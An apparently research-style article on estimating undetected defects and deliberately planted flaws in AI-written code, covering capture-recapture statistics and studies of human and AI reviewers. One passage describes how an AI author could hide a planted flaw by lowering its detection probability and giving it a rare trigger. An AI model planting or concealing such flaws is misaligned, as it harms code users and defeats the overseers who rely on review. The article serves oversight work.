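# Estimating Undetected Defects and Planted Flaws in AI-Written Code

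## What a review of AI-written code leaves unknown

In software engineering, defect estimation uses statistics to infer how many errors remain in a program, based on those that inspection and testing have found. Most of the methods are decades old and date from when people wrote the code and other people read it. They have a new use now that AI agents produce more code than people can read closely. These agents are programs built on large language models that plan a task, edit files, run tests and submit the result with little supervision.

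Suppose an AI agent submits a 3,000-line change to a payment system as a pull request, the usual way developers propose a change so that others can examine it before it joins the shared code. An engineer reads it and reports six defects. A second AI model reads it and reports five, two of which the engineer also reported. Together they have found nine distinct defects, all of them real, and the agent repairs all nine. The overseer must then decide whether to accept or reject the change.

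The repaired defects no longer bear on that decision. The ones that neither reviewer reported do, and nine reports are compatible with very different numbers of those. Let *p* be the chance that at least one of the two reviewers reports a given defect, and suppose for now that it is the same for every defect. If the change held *N* defects, the reviewers would find about *pN* of them. Having found *D*, they have left behind roughly

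*D*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

With *D* = 9 and *p* = 0.9, one defect remains. With *p* = 0.3, twenty-one remain.

A clean review is no easier to interpret, because it can mean either that the code is good or that weak reviewers missed its defects. If a pair of reviewers has a 5% chance of catching each defect, independently of the others, it will miss all the defects in a change with ten of them about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Telling the two explanations apart requires an estimate of *p*, the probability that the reviewers catch a given defect.

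### Defects, findings and detection probability

A defect is a place in the code that makes the program behave wrongly under some condition. The condition may be rare, as when a date routine runs correctly for years and then fails on one leap day. A planted flaw is a defect that its author, human or AI, added on purpose and intended to keep hidden. Residual defects are those that remain after all review and testing so far.

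A reviewer is any person, model or tool that examines code and reports defects. Each report is a finding, and a finding is false if the defect it describes does not exist. The payment case generously assumes that all nine findings were real. In practice, somebody has to separate the real findings from the false ones, and until then a reviewer who reports everything suspicious will look thorough.

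Detection probability is the chance that a given reviewer or test reports a given defect, and it can vary enormously between defects even for one reviewer. In small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude, a model from Anthropic, reported all five textbook boundary errors, such as an off-by-one error in pagination, in every run. Another five defects broke conventions that the code alone does not reveal, for instance by prorating an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days where the trade counts actual days. Claude's detection rate for these ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the defect. Ten defects are far too few to give general rates, but they show that the single *p* in the formula above is an average over defects with very different detection probabilities. The defects that remain after a review will tend to be the ones that are hard to detect.

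Recall is the share of a known set of defects that a reviewer finds. It is the closest measurable quantity to an average detection probability, but it applies to unknown defects only to the extent that they resemble the known ones. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over eighteen months, then asked AI agents to find them in copies of the code from before the fixes. The best configuration found 20.8% of them. Most of the agents' findings matched no bug in the set, but a panel of AI judges examined a sample of these unmatched findings and confirmed 84% as real bugs. Recall on the bugs that maintainers chose to fix may therefore differ a good deal from recall on all defects in the code.

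### Three things to estimate

The overseer of the payment system could be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one can mislead about the others.

Knowing the number of residual defects helps a team decide whether to pay for another round of review and how much repair work to expect. The number is a poor guide to how the program will behave, because ordinary use triggers some defects more often than others.

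The chance that the program fails in use depends on how often runs trigger each defect. Ten defects that each cause a failure in one run out of a million give a failure rate of about one in 100,000. A single defect that causes a failure in one run out of a hundred gives a rate a thousand times higher.

The chance that at least one planted flaw is present depends on the author as well as the code. Suppose the overseer puts that chance at π before review, and the review would expose such a flaw with probability *q*. If the review exposes none, the chance becomes

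π(1 − *q*) / (1 − π*q*).

If the probability of a planted flaw starts at 2%, a clean review lowers it to about 1% when the review has a *q* = 0.5 chance of catching such a flaw. With *q* = 0.1, the probability only falls to 1.8%, so the overseer has learned almost nothing from the review. An author who wants to hide a flaw will try to make *q* small, and can give the flaw a trigger so rare that ordinary use never sets it off. Overseers ask about planted flaws separately because they can't reliably check what an agent is aiming at, and because an agent that writes most of a code base has many chances to insert one. A single planted flaw in the right place may also do more harm than dozens of honest mistakes.

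The available methods were all developed for unintentional mistakes, and they differ in what they observe. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between reviewers' lists (the two shared defects in the payment case), and defect seeding uses the share of deliberately inserted defects that a reviewer finds. Both estimate how many defects remain. Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to the program and counts how many cause a test to fail, which measures how well the tests detect faults. Reliability growth models extrapolate from when defects were found. Random testing counts runs and failures, which gives direct evidence about the chance of failure in use.

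### How much code agents write, and who reads it

Nobody has a full count of AI-written code, partly because much of it carries no label. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million public repositories for traces of agents. In data running to April 2026, they found over 320,000 commits (recorded changes) a month that they could attribute to an agent. This is a lower bound, and the true number is probably much higher. In an earlier snapshot, they identified 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code. The usual method, searching for the agent's own account, would have found 3.3% of them. Other tools leave almost no mark on the commits they help to write.

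*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the closest study of how this volume affects review, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the period, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, and the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

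Automated reviewers took up much of the slack:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Approvals without any comment held steady at about half of all pull requests. The last row of the table, combined with the tripled volume, implies that roughly four times as many pull requests as before went through without a written comment from any human reviewer. The study did not measure the AI reviewers' detection probability, so we don't know whether they made up for this.

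In the study, the share of pull requests that revert an earlier change declined slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but claim no more than that because such signals miss defects that have not yet caused trouble. The payment case has the same problem. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices something wrong, so a count of reverts is another count of findings, and it can stay flat because the code is sound or because fewer people are looking. Even if the defect rate per pull request stayed the same, three times as many pull requests would bring in three times as many defects. The firm was also unusual in being keen on AI and having no cap on its budget for the tools, so other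 companies may have shifted less.

### Defect rates in AI-written code

Thinner review would matter less if agents made far fewer mistakes than people. Vendors and critics both publish counts of mistakes, but a count without a human baseline does little to show whether agents make fewer. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu and Widyasari (2026) ran static analysis, which searches code for suspect patterns without running it, on 302,600 AI-written commits and attributed 484,366 issues to them. Of these issues, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it misbehave, so most are not defects in the sense above. The more useful figure for an overseer is the 22.7% of tracked issues that remained in the latest version of the project.

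Several groups have compared AI and human code from the same or similar projects. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took code whose comments credit an AI tool and matched it with older human code of similar size, in the same language and from the same repository. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed pull requests from five commercial agents, and from people working in some of the same repositories, for 90 days after merging. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counts potential breaking changes, which could stop code that relies on the changed part from working.

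| Study | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | static-analysis alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| Mao and colleagues | high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Kraishan | reverts within 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5%, by agent | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | pull requests with a suspected security weakness | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | patches with a potential breaking change | 3.45% | 7.40% |

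Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, come closest to counting actual defects. For 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people, they traced the lines repaired in later bug fixes back to the commits that introduced them. The agents' pull requests contained a bug-introducing commit slightly less often, but the difference was negligible in size and mostly not statistically significant.

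Merged AI-written code looks no worse than human code, and slightly better on several measures. But developers had already chosen the tasks, discarded bad attempts and edited the rest. Because the tasks weren't assigned at random, agents may get the easier ones. Kraishan's pull requests also date from before August 2025, so they come from agents several generations old. Mao and colleagues found that AI code received more follow-up edits than human code over the next 30 to 90 days, which is consistent with problems that surface late.

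The kinds of defect in AI-written code are better documented than their rates. In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 studies of models up to GPT-4o, now long superseded. Functional bugs, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, appeared in 78% of the studies. Calls to functions or libraries that do not exist have no real counterpart in human-written code. The survey also reports that as models improved, crude errors became rarer and logic errors more prominent. If that trend has continued, the remaining defects are the kind that compilers do not catch.

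In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) had AI models write functions from the descriptions of human-written ones, producing 787,562 matched pairs. The AI versions were about half as long and had different faults, many of them repetitive, such as unused parameters. Analysis tools also flagged defects in code from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about two thirds of 600 tasks, although the researchers had chosen those tasks because they were prone to trouble.

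The two large comparisons contradict each other on security. Improta and colleagues found more, and more severe, security findings in AI code than in human code for Python and Java, but fewer high-severity ones for C. Mao and colleagues found fewer high-risk alerts in AI code for Python and Java, but more for C. One group analysed raw model output and the other analysed code that developers had already accepted, and they used different analysis tools. Either difference could explain the reversal. An analyser's alert count depends on the tool's detection probability and false findings as well as the number of defects, so the 26% gap in total alerts between AI and human code in the table is a 26% gap in defects only if the tool performs equally well on both. It may not, because, according to Improta and colleagues, engineers tuned today's tools and review habits on human mistakes.

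## Capture-recapture: estimating missed defects from the overlap between reviewers

Capture-recapture estimates how many defects two reviewers both missed when they examined the same code separately. The share of one reviewer's defects that the other also found is an estimate of the other's probability of detecting a defect. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later take a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably held about a fifth of the fish in the lake. In a code review, each reviewer's list is a catch, and a defect on both lists is a recapture.

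Suppose one reviewer finds *n*₁ = 25 defects in a module, another finds *n*₂ = 20, and *m* = 10 defects appear on both lists. Together the reviewers have found 35 distinct defects. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 25, or 40%. If that reviewer also found 40% of all the defects in the module, then 20 defects are 40% of the total, and the total is 50. In symbols, *m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*, which rearranges to the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

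*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

The hat marks an estimate of the true number *N*. Here the estimate implies that the reviewers missed 15 defects. In the payment system, the lists had six and five defects, with two in common. The same formula gives an estimated total of 15, of which the reviewers missed six.

The formula behaves badly when the overlap is small. With no shared defects it divides by zero, and with only a few it tends to come out too high on average. Chapman's correction, from 1951, removes most of this bias by adding one to each count:

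*N̂* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

For the module this gives 26 × 21 / 11 − 1 = 48.6, so the reviewers missed about 14 defects. The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)],

which comes to 56.4. Its square root, the standard error, is 7.5, and this is the typical size of the error due to chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from 34 to 63. Since the reviewers have already found 35 defects, they may have missed none or as many as 28. For the payment system, Chapman's estimate is 13 with a standard error of 3.7, which means four missed defects and a range from none to 11.

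### The assumptions

Those intervals account only for chance variation in which defects each reviewer notices. They are valid when five conditions hold, and breaking any of them can shift the estimate by more than the interval's width.

- The set of defects stays fixed. Both reviewers must examine the same version of the code. If the author repairs the first reviewer's findings before the second reviewer starts, no recapture is possible.
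- Somebody matches the findings correctly. Two reviewers may describe one defect in different words, or report different defects in the same function. If two of the ten matches in the module were mistaken, *m* falls to 8 and the estimated number of missed defects rises from 14 to 23. If the matcher instead overlooked two genuine matches, the right answer was 8.
- Every finding is real. Suppose five of the unshared findings on each list are false. The real lists then hold 20 and 15 defects with ten in common, and the estimate of missed defects is 4.5. Leaving the false findings in triples it.
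- The reviewers work independently. Reviewers who talk to each other share more findings, which lowers the estimate. Reviewers who specialise, one in security and the other in performance, share fewer, which raises it. Two copies of one AI model would be an extreme case of dependence.
- Every defect is equally easy to find. Strictly, it is enough for this to hold for one of the two reviewers.

An overseer can meet the first condition by freezing the code during the review, and can help meet the next two by checking the findings carefully. Keeping the reviewers apart prevents copying but does not guarantee independence, and no procedure makes all defects equally easy to find.

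### Easy and hard defects

Suppose a program contains 100 defects. Fifty are easy, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other fifty are hard, and the chance is 10%. The two reviewers work independently. On average, each finds 40 easy defects and 5 hard ones, or 45 in all. Both find a given easy defect with probability 0.64 and a given hard one with probability 0.01, so they share 32 easy defects and half a hard one. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then

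45 × 45 / 32.5 = 62.3.

The reviewers found 57.5 distinct defects on average and missed 42.5, nearly all of them hard, but the estimate implies that they missed only about five. The second reviewer found 72% of the defects on the first reviewer's list, because most of those were easy, but only 45% of the defects in the whole program.

For two equally able reviewers, the expected estimate is roughly *N* / (1 + *c*²), where *N* is the true number of defects and *c* is the standard deviation of the detection probabilities divided by their mean. Variation in these probabilities therefore lowers the estimate whenever both reviewers find the same defects hard, because they also find the same easy defects, and the resulting large overlap wrongly suggests that they missed few.

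Biologists have the same trouble with shy animals, and they built a family of models to deal with it. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, set out the four models that suit inspections, the formal reviews in which several people read a document or program in search of defects:

| Model | Reviewers differ in ability | Defects differ in difficulty |
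|---|---|---|
| M0 | no | no |
| Mt | yes | no |
| Mh | no | yes |
| Mth | yes | yes |

The *t* stands for time, because animals are easier to trap on some days than on others, and the *h* stands for heterogeneity. The Lincoln-Petersen estimator uses Mt. In Mth, the most general model, the chance that reviewer *i* finds defect *j* is the product *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. A better reviewer is therefore better at finding every defect by the same factor, so even this model cannot represent reviewers who specialize in certain kinds of defects.

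The best-known estimator for Mh is the jackknife, which Burnham and Overton proposed in 1978. It starts from *D*, the number of distinct defects that *k* reviewers found. Dropping one reviewer would remove the defects that only that reviewer reported. If *f*₁ is the number of defects that exactly one reviewer found, the average loss from dropping a reviewer is *f*₁/*k*. The jackknife then treats the shortfall in *D* as proportional to 1/*k* and extrapolates to an unlimited number of reviewers:

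*N̂* = *D* + *f*₁(*k* − 1)/*k*.

Higher-order versions also use the numbers of defects that two or more reviewers found. With two reviewers the formula reduces to *D* + *f*₁/2, which is at most 1.5*D*, however many defects the reviewers missed.

Anne Chao's 1987 estimator for Mh uses *f*₁ together with *f*₂, the number of defects that exactly two reviewers found:

*N̂* = *D* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Many defects with a single finder and few with two suggest that many more have none. The formula comes from an inequality. For a defect with detection probability *p*, let *w* = (1 − *p*)ᵏ be the chance that all *k* reviewers miss it, and let *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*) be the odds that one reviewer finds it. Summing over all defects, the expected numbers with no finder, one finder and two finders are

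*F*₀ = Σ*w*, *F*₁ = *k*Σ*wr*, *F*₂ = ½*k*(*k* − 1)Σ*wr*².

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that (Σ*wr*)² is at most Σ*w* × Σ*wr*². Substituting the three expressions gives

*F*₀ ≥ [(*k* − 1)/*k*] × *F*₁² / (2*F*₂).

The two sides are equal when all defects are equally hard to find. If difficulty varies, the true number of missed defects is larger than the right-hand side. Chao's estimate is therefore a lower bound on average, though in a single review it can exceed the true number by chance. Her formula leaves out the factor (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is close to one when there are many reviewers. With only two reviewers the factor is one half, so the estimate is about twice as large as it should be if all defects are equally hard to find.

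Applying these estimators to the expected counts from the program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects shows how much they recover:

| | Two reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct defects found | 57.5 | 67.1 |
| Estimate under M0 | 62.3 | 68.0 |
| Jackknife | 70.0 | 79.0 |
| Chao's estimator | 67.1 | 79.6 |
| True number | 100 | 100 |

Adding two reviewers barely improves the M0 estimate, because four reviewers overlap on the easy defects even more than two do. The heterogeneity estimators are more accurate but still underestimate the total number of defects by a fifth.

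Another approach uses sample coverage, which is the summed detection probability of the defects already found divided by the sum over all defects. A simple estimate of coverage is 1 − *f*₁/*S*, where *S* is the number of findings, including repeats. Dividing *D* by the coverage gives a first estimate of the total number of defects, and a further term corrects for heterogeneity. With four reviewers in the example, coverage is about 91% although they have found only 67% of the defects, because the easy defects account for most of the total detection probability. The first estimate is therefore too low, and the heterogeneity term has to make up the difference.

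### Why the overlap cannot settle the number

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, treat the unseen part of a population as missing data and show that even the best estimator of its size relies on an assumption that the observed lists cannot test.

The module with two reviewers is the simplest case. Ten defects are on both lists, 15 are only on the first and 10 only on the second. Let *x* be the number on neither. Among the 20 defects that the second reviewer found, the first reviewer found 10 and missed 10, which is odds of 1. Among the defects that the second reviewer missed, the first found 15 and missed *x*, which is odds of 15/*x*. Independence means that the two odds are equal, so *x* = 15, the Lincoln-Petersen answer. Now suppose instead that the second odds are ξ times the first. Then *x*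 = 15/ξ:

| ξ | Defects that both reviewers missed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 75 |

Every row reproduces the three observed counts exactly, so no test on those counts can distinguish between the rows. Keeping the reviewers apart does not guarantee that ξ = 1. In the program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects, the reviewers were independent on every defect, but ξ for the whole program is about 0.11 because mixing easy and hard defects has the same effect on the counts as collusion between the reviewers.

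For any number of reviewers, the probability of the observed data splits into two factors. The first describes how the defects that reviewers found divide among the possible combinations of finders, and it does not depend on the total *N*. The second describes how many of the *N* defects at least one reviewer found. It contains two unknowns, *N* and the chance that every reviewer misses a given defect, but only one observation, the number found, *D*. Fifty defects with a 30% chance of being missed by everyone lead to 35 findings on average, and so do 350 defects with a 90% chance. To choose between them, the analyst has to assume how the unseen combination, "nobody found it", relates to the combinations that did occur.

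Adding reviewers produces more observable combinations of who found each defect, but the defects nobody found remain unobserved. With three reviewers, the standard assumption is that the association between the first two reviewers' findings is the same among defects the third found as among defects the third missed. With four, the assumption concerns ratios of such associations, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge whether it is plausible. Models that sort defects into classes, such as easy and hard to find, can identify the total only if there are at least twice as many reviewers as classes. Two classes therefore require at least four reviewers, and the analyst must still be right that there are only two. A third class of defects that no reviewer could find would not change any reviewer's findings.

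Their case study shows the size of the problem. It uses four lists of civilians who died in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999, which together contain 4,400 distinct deaths. Assuming that two of the lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, are independent gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths, with a 95% interval from 8,074 to 11,308. The standard assumption for four lists gives 16,941 from the same data, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. The researchers prefer the first estimate because the two organisations interviewed refugees in similar places and did not deliberately seek or avoid each other's witnesses. Lowering ξ for those two lists from 1 to 0.7 raises that estimate from 9,691 to 12,942.

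They advise justifying the assumption from knowledge of how the lists arose, reporting how the estimate changes when the assumption fails, and publishing no estimate if no assumption is defensible. For code review, the justification would have to cover which defects reviewers tend to miss together. Researchers can gather evidence on that by giving reviewers material whose defects the researchers already know and comparing the estimate with the true count.

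### Tests on human inspections

The first applications of capture-recapture to software had no true defect count to check the estimates against. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects and seeing how many a tester found, and a year later S. L. Basin replaced the planted defects with those that another tester had found. Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs brought the method to inspections in 1992, using inspectors who searched design documents separately before meeting to discuss them. In 13 such inspections, the number of defects found ranged from about 15 to about 200. The Bell Labs group used model Mt, and the inspectors, when asked, said its estimates seemed plausible. However, inspectors who have overlooked the same hard defects would probably find a low estimate plausible too.

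Later experiments used known defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had inspectors search a text for 38 spelling and grammar errors, and the uncorrected estimates were too low. To correct this, they split the errors into groups by how many inspectors had found each one and estimated each group separately. Splitting at 40% of the inspectors reduced the underestimate, but putting all errors found by only one inspector in their own group produced an overestimate, so the result depended heavily on how the analyst grouped the errors.

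Briand and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, with data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Software professionals had inspected requirements documents, which describe what a program should do, for an automated teller machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. There were eight documents, counting revised versions separately, with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors each. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from the inspectors of each document, computed the estimates and compared them with the known totals. With small teams, the median errors were large and negative:

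| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0, maximum likelihood | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, maximum likelihood | −45% | −34% |
| Mh, jackknife | −52% | −28% |

The jackknife did poorly with two inspectors, as expected, because its estimate cannot exceed one and a half times *D*. With four or more inspectors, the models that allow for heterogeneity had median errors of only 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences between inspectors added little, perhaps because these inspectors were all experienced.

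Chao's estimators had the most accurate median estimates, but they occasionally overestimated by a wide margin, and the largest estimate for any three-inspector team was fifteen times the true number. For Mh, Chao's estimator also produced no estimate for 13% of teams with fewer than four inspectors, because no defect was found by exactly two inspectors. The jackknife almost always produced an estimate and varied less, so the researchers recommended it for teams of four or more, with Chao's estimator as an alternative for teams of five or more.

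They also tried to correct the small teams' estimates by calibration, but this failed for both two and three inspectors. If estimates for past documents were 50% too low, for example, one could double the next estimate, but that also doubles its random error. The bias also differed between documents, so calibration left the worst underestimates too low and turned the mild ones into overestimates.

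The method had easier conditions in these tests than it would in a real review. The researchers knew the defects in advance, so false findings did not matter, and two people merged different descriptions of the same defect before the analysis. The "true" totals for the NASA documents counted only defects that developers had found later in the project, so the real underestimates may have been larger. Most changes also get fewer than four separate readers. At the firm that He and colleagues followed, about a third of pull requests ended up with no human review.

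*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from a larger set of inspectors, 73 in all, and found sample-coverage estimators better suited to inspections than the jackknife. It also worked out how many inspectors each estimator needs to come within 5% to 20% of the true count. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, from North Dakota State University, also favoured the coverage estimators and found that they needed the fewest inspectors. These results do not flatly contradict the NASA comparison, in which the estimator for Mth was also based on coverage and had a competitive median error, but was marked down for occasional extreme estimates.

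Nearly all of this work concerns documents, but Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, tested capture-recapture on C programs. They found that a correction based on earlier inspections improved the estimates significantly. The ordinary Mt estimate was consistently too high, and Briand and colleagues report that this was probably because the inspectors had already found almost all the defects. The usual warning that capture-recapture underestimates therefore applies only when a good number of hard-to-find defects remain.

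Most of these studies evaluated point estimates. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) examined intervals, using data from two inspection experiments, because an interval conveys more than a point estimate. This holds only if the interval has good coverage, meaning that it contains the true number as often as it should, and bias can make coverage poor. For the program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 62 with a standard error of 2.9 and a 95% interval from 56 to 68. The true number, 100, is thirteen standard errors above the estimate. The large overlap that causes the bias also narrows the interval, so the estimate looks precise even though it is far too low.

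Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, built intervals from past inspections instead. The method describes each past inspection by the share of defects the team found and by the spread between its best and worst inspector. It then looks for defect totals that would make the new inspection resemble the old ones. On half of the NASA data, the mean absolute error was 6.6%. On the other half, the method's confidence was low and Padberg discarded the estimates. An estimator that can indicate when its estimates are unreliable would be valuable to an overseer. The test favored the method, though, because the database for each estimate included other inspections of the same document or an earlier version of it.

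### Deciding on a second inspection

These estimates were meant to help teams decide whether to inspect a document again. Some companies compared the number of findings with a historical average, treating a high count as a sign of a poor document and a low one as a sign of a poor inspection. That rule could lead a team to needlessly reinspect an excellent document because it had few defects to find, or to pass a bad document because a weak inspection found an average number.

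El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, state the alternative as an inequality. The team estimates the inspection's effectiveness, the share of defects it found, and accepts the document if

*D* / *N̂* ≥ *Q*,

where *Q* is a threshold that the organisation has chosen. Otherwise somebody inspects it again. They used thresholds of 57%, the average effectiveness of code inspections in an earlier review of the literature, and 70%, to represent the best practice.

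Reviewers found an estimated 72% of the module's defects (35/48.6), so it passes at both the 57% and 70% thresholds. For the payment system the estimate is 69% (9/13), which passes at 57% and narrowly fails at 70%. Neither verdict is secure, because at the upper ends of the intervals the share found drops to 55% for the module and 44% for the payment system, below both thresholds.

A decision can be right even when the estimate behind it is wrong. If a team finds 20 of 30 defects and estimates the total at 24, its estimated effectiveness is 83% instead of the true 67%, but both figures are above a threshold of 57%, so the decision is the same. El-Emam and Laitenberger therefore judged the estimators by the decisions based on them as well as by their errors. They simulated two people inspecting a document with 30 defects, with 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of defect difficulty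 and inspector ability.

Chapman's estimator did best overall, partly because it always returned a number. When each inspector had a 45% chance of finding every defect, its median error was −3%. When two thirds of the defects were hard, with a 5% chance each, the median error was −57%. If all the defects were that hard, the inspectors rarely shared any, and the estimate was typically 85% too low. At the 57% threshold, the rule with Chapman's estimator made the right decision in the following shares of simulated inspections:

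| Chance that each inspector finds a defect | Rule based on Chapman | Always accept |
|---|---|---|
| 45% for every defect | 82% | 91% |
| 30% for every defect | 43% | 19% |
| 45% for two thirds of defects, 5% for the rest | 22% | 12% |

Accepting every document is the natural comparison because that was common practice. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, more than half of the respondents had never reinspected anything. The rule was slightly worse than this default after good inspections, because it sometimes led to needless reinspection, and better after poor ones. In the last row of the table, it still led to the wrong decision more than three times out of four, almost always to accept a document that needed reinspection.

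From these results, El-Emam and Laitenberger concluded that Chapman's estimator is a reasonable choice for two inspectors, but acknowledged that decisions based on it were often less than 70% accurate. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, had judged every model too inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The conclusions differ because Briand and colleagues wanted estimates close to the true number of defects, while El-Emam and Laitenberger looked for an improvement on never reinspecting. An overseer who wants to know how many defects remain in a change needs the stricter standard used in the 1997 paper.

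The threshold also has to reflect the consequences of each kind of error. Padberg argues that overestimating is safer, since inspecting good code twice wastes some effort while accepting bad code lets its defects through. Most of the estimators underestimate, so a team could raise *Q* or apply the rule to the upper end of the interval. Both choices mean more reinspections, and neither helps much when a large group of hard defects appears on none of the reviewers' lists.

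It is unclear how many teams ever ran their inspections this way. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most of the software research evaluated models, that most studies recommended the jackknife for Mh, and that reports of practical experience were lacking. They proposed an inspection process with decision points based on the estimates. Asking inspectors to guess their own effectiveness was already a simpler alternative. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which these guesses had a median error of zero, but they add that relying entirely on them would make the decision harder for anyone else to check.

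## Capture-recapture when the reviewers are AI models

The usual problem with human inspectors was having too few of them. The estimators that allow for easy and hard defects need about four people to read the same code, and most changes never get that many. An AI model removes this limit because repeating a review costs so little. Paina and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, review all 20 projects in PROBE, about 1.1 million lines of code, ten times at $15 a run.

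Capture-recapture first requires that the set of defects stay fixed, and ten reviews of a frozen copy of the code meet that condition. The other conditions are harder to meet. Runs of one model may miss the same defects for the same reasons, someone has to match thousands of findings, and many findings may be false.

### Ten reviews by one model

To compile the 2,457 maintainer-fixed bugs in PROBE, the researchers copied the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and examined the 13,254 commits that followed. Language models identified 4,296 commits that fixed bugs, extracted the individual bugs, and discarded duplicates and bugs that did not yet exist in the January copy. The researchers checked 100 entries by hand and rejected 12, so the list contains some errors.

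An agent that reviews a whole project in one session reports a handful of findings and recovers under 1% of these bugs. The researchers therefore divided the projects into 740 portions and gave each to a separate session, with a description of the project and excerpts of the code that calls that portion. Recall then ranged from 5.3%, for Luna at low reasoning effort, to 20.8%, for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort. Higher recall came mostly from reporting more findings, and the share that matched a maintainer's fix stayed between 5% and 8% across configurations.

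We can check the Lincoln-Petersen formula directly against the ten Luna runs, all at medium effort. An average run reported 2,636 distinct findings, and about 57% of them also appeared in any given other run. Dividing 2,636 by 0.57 gives an estimated total of about 4,600. Two runs together report about 3,800 distinct findings, so if that estimate were right, further runs would add only about 850 more. Five runs actually produced 5,689 distinct findings, and ten runs produced 7,472.

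The simple model still fails when it uses all ten runs. The M0 model of the previous section, which assumes that every finding has the same chance of appearing in a run, gives an estimated total of 7,577 findings. That would leave only 105 still to be found, but the tenth run alone added about 300 new ones, judging by the curve that Paina and colleagues fitted to the data.

That curve comes from a model called the stable-beta process. It assumes an unlimited supply of possible findings, each with its own probability *p* of appearing in a run. The number of possible findings with a probability near *p* is proportional to

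*p*^(−1−σ) × (1 − *p*)^(*c*+σ−1).

As *p* approaches zero, the first factor grows without limit, so the supply contains infinitely many very rare findings. Their probabilities are so small that each run still reports a finite number, α on average. Two runs share a fraction (1 − σ)/(1 + *c*) of their findings. For Luna, the fit gives α = 2,644, σ = 0.287 and *c* = 0.254, so the shared fraction is 0.713/1.254, or 57%, which matches the observed value. The model also reproduces how many findings appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on up to ten. The researchers also tried two models with a finite supply, but neither fit.

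The fitted curve shows how an estimator that allows for heterogeneity would have fared. The last row extrapolates far beyond the data:

| Runs | Distinct findings | Total by Chao's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,800 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 5,700 | 8,800 |
| 10 | 7,500 | 11,400 |
| 100 | 16,700 | 24,400 |

Chao's estimate is meant as a lower bound, and it is a reasonable one after any given number of runs. But it rises as fast as the list of findings, so it never settles, however long an overseer waits. After many runs, the number of distinct findings grows in proportion to the number of runs raised to the power σ. Each doubling of the runs therefore adds about 22%, and the count eventually exceeds every earlier estimate.

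A finite program has a finite number of defects. If it has *U* real defects and the runs have produced *K* distinct findings, at least a fraction 1 − *U*/*K* of those findings must be false. If *K* kept growing without limit, nearly all the new findings would eventually be false. However, nobody knows *U*, and it is impossible to tell from the counts whether a finding that appeared in one run of ten is a subtle defect or a mistake by the model.

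### Misses that models have in common

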